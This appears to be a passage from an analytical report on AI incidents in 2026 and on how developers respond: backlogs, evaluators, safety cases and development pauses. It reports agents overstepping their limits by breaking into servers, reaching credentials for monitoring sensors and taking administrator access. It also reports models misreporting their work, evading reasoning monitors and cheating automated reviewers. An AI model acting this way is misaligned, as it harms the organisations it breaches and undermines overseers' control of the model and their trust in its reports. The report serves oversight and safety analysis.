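The formula for a single delay treats each lesson as if people could start on it at once. In practice incidents queue for the same staff. Suppose a developer finds 20 incidents a month at first and the number doubles every four months. Its staff can investigate and fix 40 a month, and this capacity grows by 5% a month. Arrivals pass capacity after *t* months, when

20 × 2^(*t*/4) = 40 × 1.05^*t*,

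which gives a *t* of about 5.6.

| Invented example | New incidents a month | Capacity a month | Incidents waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| After 4 months | 40 | 49 | 0 |
| After 8 months | 80 | 59 | About 20 |
| After 12 months | 160 | 72 | About 220 |
| After 16 months | 320 | 87 | About 830 |

For almost half a year nothing seems wrong, and a manager looking for savings might think the team is too large. By the end of the year, the team would need about three months to clear its backlog, even if no new incidents arrived.

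Doubling the staff at the start would postpone the crossing by another 5.6 months. A redesign that prevents three quarters of incidents would postpone it by about 11 months, to month 17. The redesign offsets two doublings, or eight months of growth in incidents, and capacity keeps growing during those eight months. But incidents would still double every four months afterwards, so the developer would need another equally effective redesign roughly every 11 months. Each one would have to address causes that the earlier redesigns did not remove.

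To keep up without redesigns, capacity would have to grow by 19% a month, which means multiplying the team by eight every year. Few organisations could manage that for long. At OpenAI, researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and through people moving from other research. That is about 7% a month, which would delay the crossing in the example only from 5.6 months to 6.8. The comparison is loose because OpenAI was counting research rather than incident response, and growth picked up after the Hugging Face breach.

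The example also treats every incident as the same amount of work. Fixes that each dealt with four incidents sharing a cause would help as much as the redesign. But the Hugging Face breach alone led OpenAI to change its containment, monitoring, training and incident response, so even a short queue could overwhelm a company.

The most doubtful assumption is that incidents double every four months. That pace comes from METR's time horizon, and there is no strong reason to expect incidents to follow it. Danger doesn't rise in proportion to the length of the tasks an agent can do. An agent that can complete nine of the ten steps in an attack may do no damage, while a slightly better one completes the attack. Danger also depends on what an agent can reach. A model with twice its predecessor's time horizon may be less dangerous to outsiders if it has no internet connection and its predecessor had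 one.

### Incident counts and incident rates

Counting real incidents would be better than borrowing a trend, but the number that people know about is the product of three things:

known incidents = use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents found.

Suppose that in one year the number of tasks given to models triples, models become half as likely to cause an incident in each task, and better searches raise the share of incidents found from 20% to 40%. The number of known incidents would triple even though the models had become safer per task.

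Use of agents is growing quickly enough to affect incident rates. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay, up 62% from September. The heaviest users more than doubled their spending. Some of the increase may reflect more expensive models rather than more tasks. But if incidents grew by 19% in a month while use grew by 62%, the rate per unit of use would fall by about a quarter.

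The share of incidents that are found has also been rising. Anthropic and OpenAI searched their old records after July, so part of the increase in known incidents in late 2026 comes from events in earlier months. McGregor adds that many companies keep "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, without labelling them as incidents. If they relabelled these records, the totals would rise suddenly.

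Aviation researchers avoid some of these problems by dividing accidents by departures. For AI, the natural equivalent would be incidents per million tasks or per thousand hours of agents' work. The developers' accounts of the 2026 incidents don't give such a rate for ordinary use. They sometimes give rates for tests, but the tests differ too much to show a trend. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, which deliberately gave agents internet access, the share of runs with unauthorised actions was almost 2,000 times the share of runs with break-ins in Anthropic's evaluations. McGregor believes that AI products are broadly getting safer, and points out that incident records would be the best way for companies to prove it. Without a rate for ordinary use, neither his optimism nor the fear that incidents are multiplying rapidly has good support.

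#### Whether better models behave better

A developer can learn more by giving the same test to successive models. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards in customers' versions, did so 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. If this result holds outside the test, incidents per task could fall faster than use grows, and the backlog would shrink without extra staff.

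OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, so the result is better evidence that OpenAI corrected that behaviour than that Astra respects limits in general. A score of zero also doesn't rule out rare failures. Zero failures in 300 runs, for instance, would be compatible with a true failure rate of 1%, or about 10,000 failures in a million runs.

Results for later models are more mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that a similar score from such a model means developers are falling behind, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise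 them. He may be too pessimistic about what the scores mean, but a model that conceals problems would lower the share of incidents found, so the number of recorded incidents could fall even as the danger grew.

### How serious the incidents were

A fast-growing backlog would be tolerable if the incidents in it were trivial. The newsletter AI Central argues that most of those in 2026 were minor when examined individually. In Philadelphia, for instance, a spam filter stopped Claude's false tip, and otherwise a person would have had to review it before it reached an investigator. OpenAI's agents made unauthorised edits on Wikimedia's sites and changed the configuration of a citation tool, but Wikimedia found no altered public content and no compromised systems. AI Central likens coverage of AI incidents to coverage of plane crashes, which makes people overestimate the risk because rare, dramatic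 events get reported and uneventful use does not.

This usefully corrects the headlines and is right about the missing denominator, but some of the details are less reassuring. Wikimedia called the agents' activity "potentially malicious" and believes their millions of automated requests may have contributed to a partial outage of its database Wikidata in May. In Philadelphia, the police's precautions, rather than Anthropic's, limited the harm, and the next organisation that receives a false report from an agent may have a weaker spam filter.

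The Hugging Face breach is harder to call minor. Axios reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. In a separate run that day, another model used a key left behind by earlier agents to give itself administrator access. Nobody has reported that the agents used the sensor credentials to interfere with the monitoring. But even if this intrusion did little damage, the agents' access to those credentials is important evidence about how long the company's other safeguards might last.

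A run of minor incidents is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If one incident in a hundred were catastrophic, there would be an 82% chance of seeing none among the first 20. The record of 2026 can therefore be evidence that most incidents aren't catastrophic, but it can't show that none will be. People who expect severe incidents soon rely mostly on arguments about what more capable models could do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine describes the prediction of a government's overthrow that soon as an outlier, and most people in the field who fear such events expect them to be years away.

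How much delay is acceptable depends on when the danger will arrive, which is disputed. If Christiano's six-month horizon is right, another delay like OpenAI's 128 days would use up 70% of it. If the danger is five years away, a company could go through the same process 14 times before then.

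## Attempts to speed up learning or slow development

A company that can't finish its safeguards in time can try to learn faster, or it can slow its work on capabilities. By December 2026 the leading developers had begun to do some of both, though several of the measures were only weeks old.

### Automated research on fixes

AI agents might take over some of the engineering work that delays repairs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had Claude Opus 4.8 correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models. The behaviours included deception, cheating for a higher score, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

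For each kind of failure, four agents surveyed the research literature, and five others then looked for a fix in parallel. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read each other's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

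The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method with shares of 80%, 80% and 10% scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that leaves any one test unimproved scores zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on only one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

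Anthropic reported that the best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

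Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upward. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of three points, the top score would overstate its method's quality by about eight points. On deception, the agents' winning methods averaged 85% and the human proposals 20%, but Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Researchers at frontier developers, with more time and resources, might have done better.

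People had already set the agents' goals by choosing the failures, picking the tests, and deciding what counted as cheating or unacceptable damage. Their ideas for fixes were less necessary, since 30 runs that started from a human proposal did about as well as 30 that didn't.

That division of labour would have been harder to arrange for the incidents of 2026. Nobody had a test for agents leaving each other notes in a software service until agents did it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is new or rare, and suggest building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test. But METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, so people will probably have to do much of this work for now.

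The method also depends on short experiments. Five agents testing 150 methods make 30 attempts each. If each attempt took three days because the failure appeared only during long tasks, the search would last 90 days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the model to 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the released version. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 had tuned its data to the same audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

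### Who checks the automated researcher

The agents produced 1,601 methods in the main experiment. At an hour per description, one person would need about 40 working weeks to read them all. People can read about only the winning methods, but then they depend on software to catch anything that went wrong during the process.

In this experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research and also checked it for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that Claude recognised in its own work. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that Claude caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that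 future models may not.

Two independent reviewers who each miss one fault in ten will together miss only one in a hundred. Two copies of one model may miss the same faults, and then the second adds almost nothing. A company could use another developer's model as the checker, though models trained on similar data may still miss some of the same faults. The problem will grow if developers rely on AI for more of their defences. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

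Honest agents can mislead people too. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe research that looks convincing but contains a serious error that neither people nor agents notice. This is worse than failing to find a fix, because the company trusts an unsafe model instead of knowing that it has no fix. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by letting tests decide whether a method worked, but someone still has to judge whether the tests are good enough, which another test can't settle. Automation therefore eases a shortage of engineers who can try out fixes, but increases the value of people who can judge the evidence.

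### Outside evaluators

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a great idea and said "we will do the same". Such *embedded evaluators* could notice problems that a company's own staff overlook, and other companies would have more reason to trust the evaluators' account of an incident.

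Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to embed outside evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes METR's terms at Anthropic. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research, one of four groups it signed up in November, along with METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
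|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced in mid-October | Agreement signed on 16 November |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
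| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR may question them in public | OpenAI may request them, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

These are better terms than METR and Redwood had in the summer, when the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach. thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs. His concern is reasonable, because the May and June warnings at OpenAI were in records that nobody had a reason to request, and an evaluator with a fixed list of questions could easily miss something similar.

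Neither company has let anyone else decide whether it should stop. Amodei says the evaluators' job is to check that a company follows the practices it claims to, report incidents and help assess alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants legislation to provide the power to block a dangerous model. In September, California's governor signed two laws that set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

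Editorial control was hard to negotiate. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. The negotiators also discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would stop someone who has just seen a failure at one company from looking for it at another.

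Funding can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic pays for the work of Faculty, the first embedded evaluator it named. Faculty is part of the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such arrangements, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Non-profits that fund their own work avoid this conflict but have to raise the money elsewhere.

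Even with good terms, the teams are small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice, and expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

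Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the people who could do this work. Tom's Guide cites a film, *The AI Doc*, as saying that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety. That figure is hard to reconcile with the fact that Anthropic recently moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, so the film must be using a narrow definition. The pool of experienced investigators is nevertheless small. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each staffed a team of 50, they would need 200 people and would recruit many of them from the groups that build safeguards.

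Evaluators also need employees to tell them where to look. In the weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reposts a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals, whatever the reason for them, may have deprived the new evaluators of some of their best leads.

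### A safety case before training

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The proposal concerns the decision to train a model, whereas evaluators usually become involved after that decision has been made.

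*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already recommended that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. OpenAI added a procedure, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team's safety argument has to cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Someone outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and each can veto the training run.

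The veto addresses Kroll and colleagues' complaint about safety reviews that have no power to stop anything. The written argument could also help when knowledge is split between teams. To justify the training run in which agents first left each other notes in May, someone would have had to write down why agents could not communicate through the software service. The people who saw the message board could then have contradicted that specific claim. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run when a new problem undermines a safety case, so contradicting the claim could have led to a pause.

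The Indian Express reports that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied to the restart of 7 July, which involved tests. OpenAI has since extended safety reviews to other stages.

How far a safety case can be trusted depends on how hard someone has tried to refute it. The reviewers with a veto all work for the company that wants the run to continue, and they have limited time to read long technical arguments. The dissenter needs enough time and seniority to press objections. Otherwise the company will follow its procedure but learn little, as Barkett and colleagues found in older industries.

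In September OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. By 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases, but outsiders can't tell from that statement how good they are. Apollo's work may provide the first real check. Its team will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tough tests provoke such subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The team has four months, so its two reports are unlikely to appear before about March 2027.

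### Slowing the frontier

Amodei wants to pace AI development so that companies have time to align and protect each model and outside evaluators can confirm that they have done so. He would use that time for alignment, testing, more reliable operations, and research into what happens inside models. In his November essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

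His September plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that Anthropic had committed only to being inspected, while every step that would slow it down depended on others. Coordination among companies would also need an exemption from competition law.

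In November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build their successors. The limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

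Such a wait has more effect as development gets faster. The table assumes, for illustration, that work on the next model cannot begin until the wait ends.

| Time needed to build the next model | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 210 days (75% longer) |
| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 120 days (four times as long) |

Researchers could keep working with the older model, so the slowdown would be smaller in practice. The wait would still set a minimum length for each cycle, which matters most if AI shortens the rest of the cycle.

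A 14-day wait would help people learn only if they found the model's faults in that time. Fourteen days is short compared with the delays in 2026. OpenAI took 55 days to shut down the message board after first seeing it, and Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest break-in of April. Even a 90-day wait might have ended before Anthropic noticed. Both companies have better monitoring now, but they would still need to study a new model actively during the wait.

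#### What Anthropic did with the time

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This partly answers Infobae. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

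The transfer of staff is the best available evidence that time gained goes to safety work. That evidence would be stronger if Anthropic also published how long the staff stayed in their new jobs and what share of its computing power went with them. A company that delays pretraining can still improve its existing models and sell more products.

Six weeks is also small compared with the recent acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. If a company moving at twice its old pace stopped all progress for six weeks, it would still advance as far in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to in 92 weeks.

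#### The fear of losing ground

Amodei calls the delay "substantial" because leads in the industry are short. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his view that American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six months to a year. A complete six-week halt in progress would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead. The "extra year or two" he hopes to gain would use up all of it. His larger aim therefore requires China to slow down as well, or the United States to lengthen its lead. He supports both, through negotiation and limits on exports of advanced chips, but neither is within a developer's control.

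Domestic rivals have not waited, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan. Investors seemed less worried than the argument about competition would suggest, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. However, a single day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence about the cost of a delay.

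President Donald Trump objects on economic grounds to slowing AI development. He has praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and is unwilling to hold back an industry that drives growth and the stock market, Formosa Deportiva reports. He did encourage companies to hire an outside auditor or evaluator under the voluntary accord he presented in September. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that month that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a product without an agreement, but the example is less helpful for a company that would like to wait and expects its competitors to carry on.

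Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, distrusts the proposed regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects costly rules to protect rich companies from newcomers that can't afford to comply. This second danger seems easier to reduce, since a law can be limited to the most capable models. But the developers of those models would also be the regulator's main source of expertise.

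Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits to address the problem of competition. Before a model crossed each agreed level of capability, its developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI says its own pause hurt its competitive position, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

OpenAI would base the levels partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

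(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity takes few resources to calculate, and models are less likely to reach its limit than the top score on a fixed set of tasks. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that figures from different developers are hard to compare, and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

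OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. At the start of December, Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's earlier pauses were still unilateral decisions that each company could reverse on its own.
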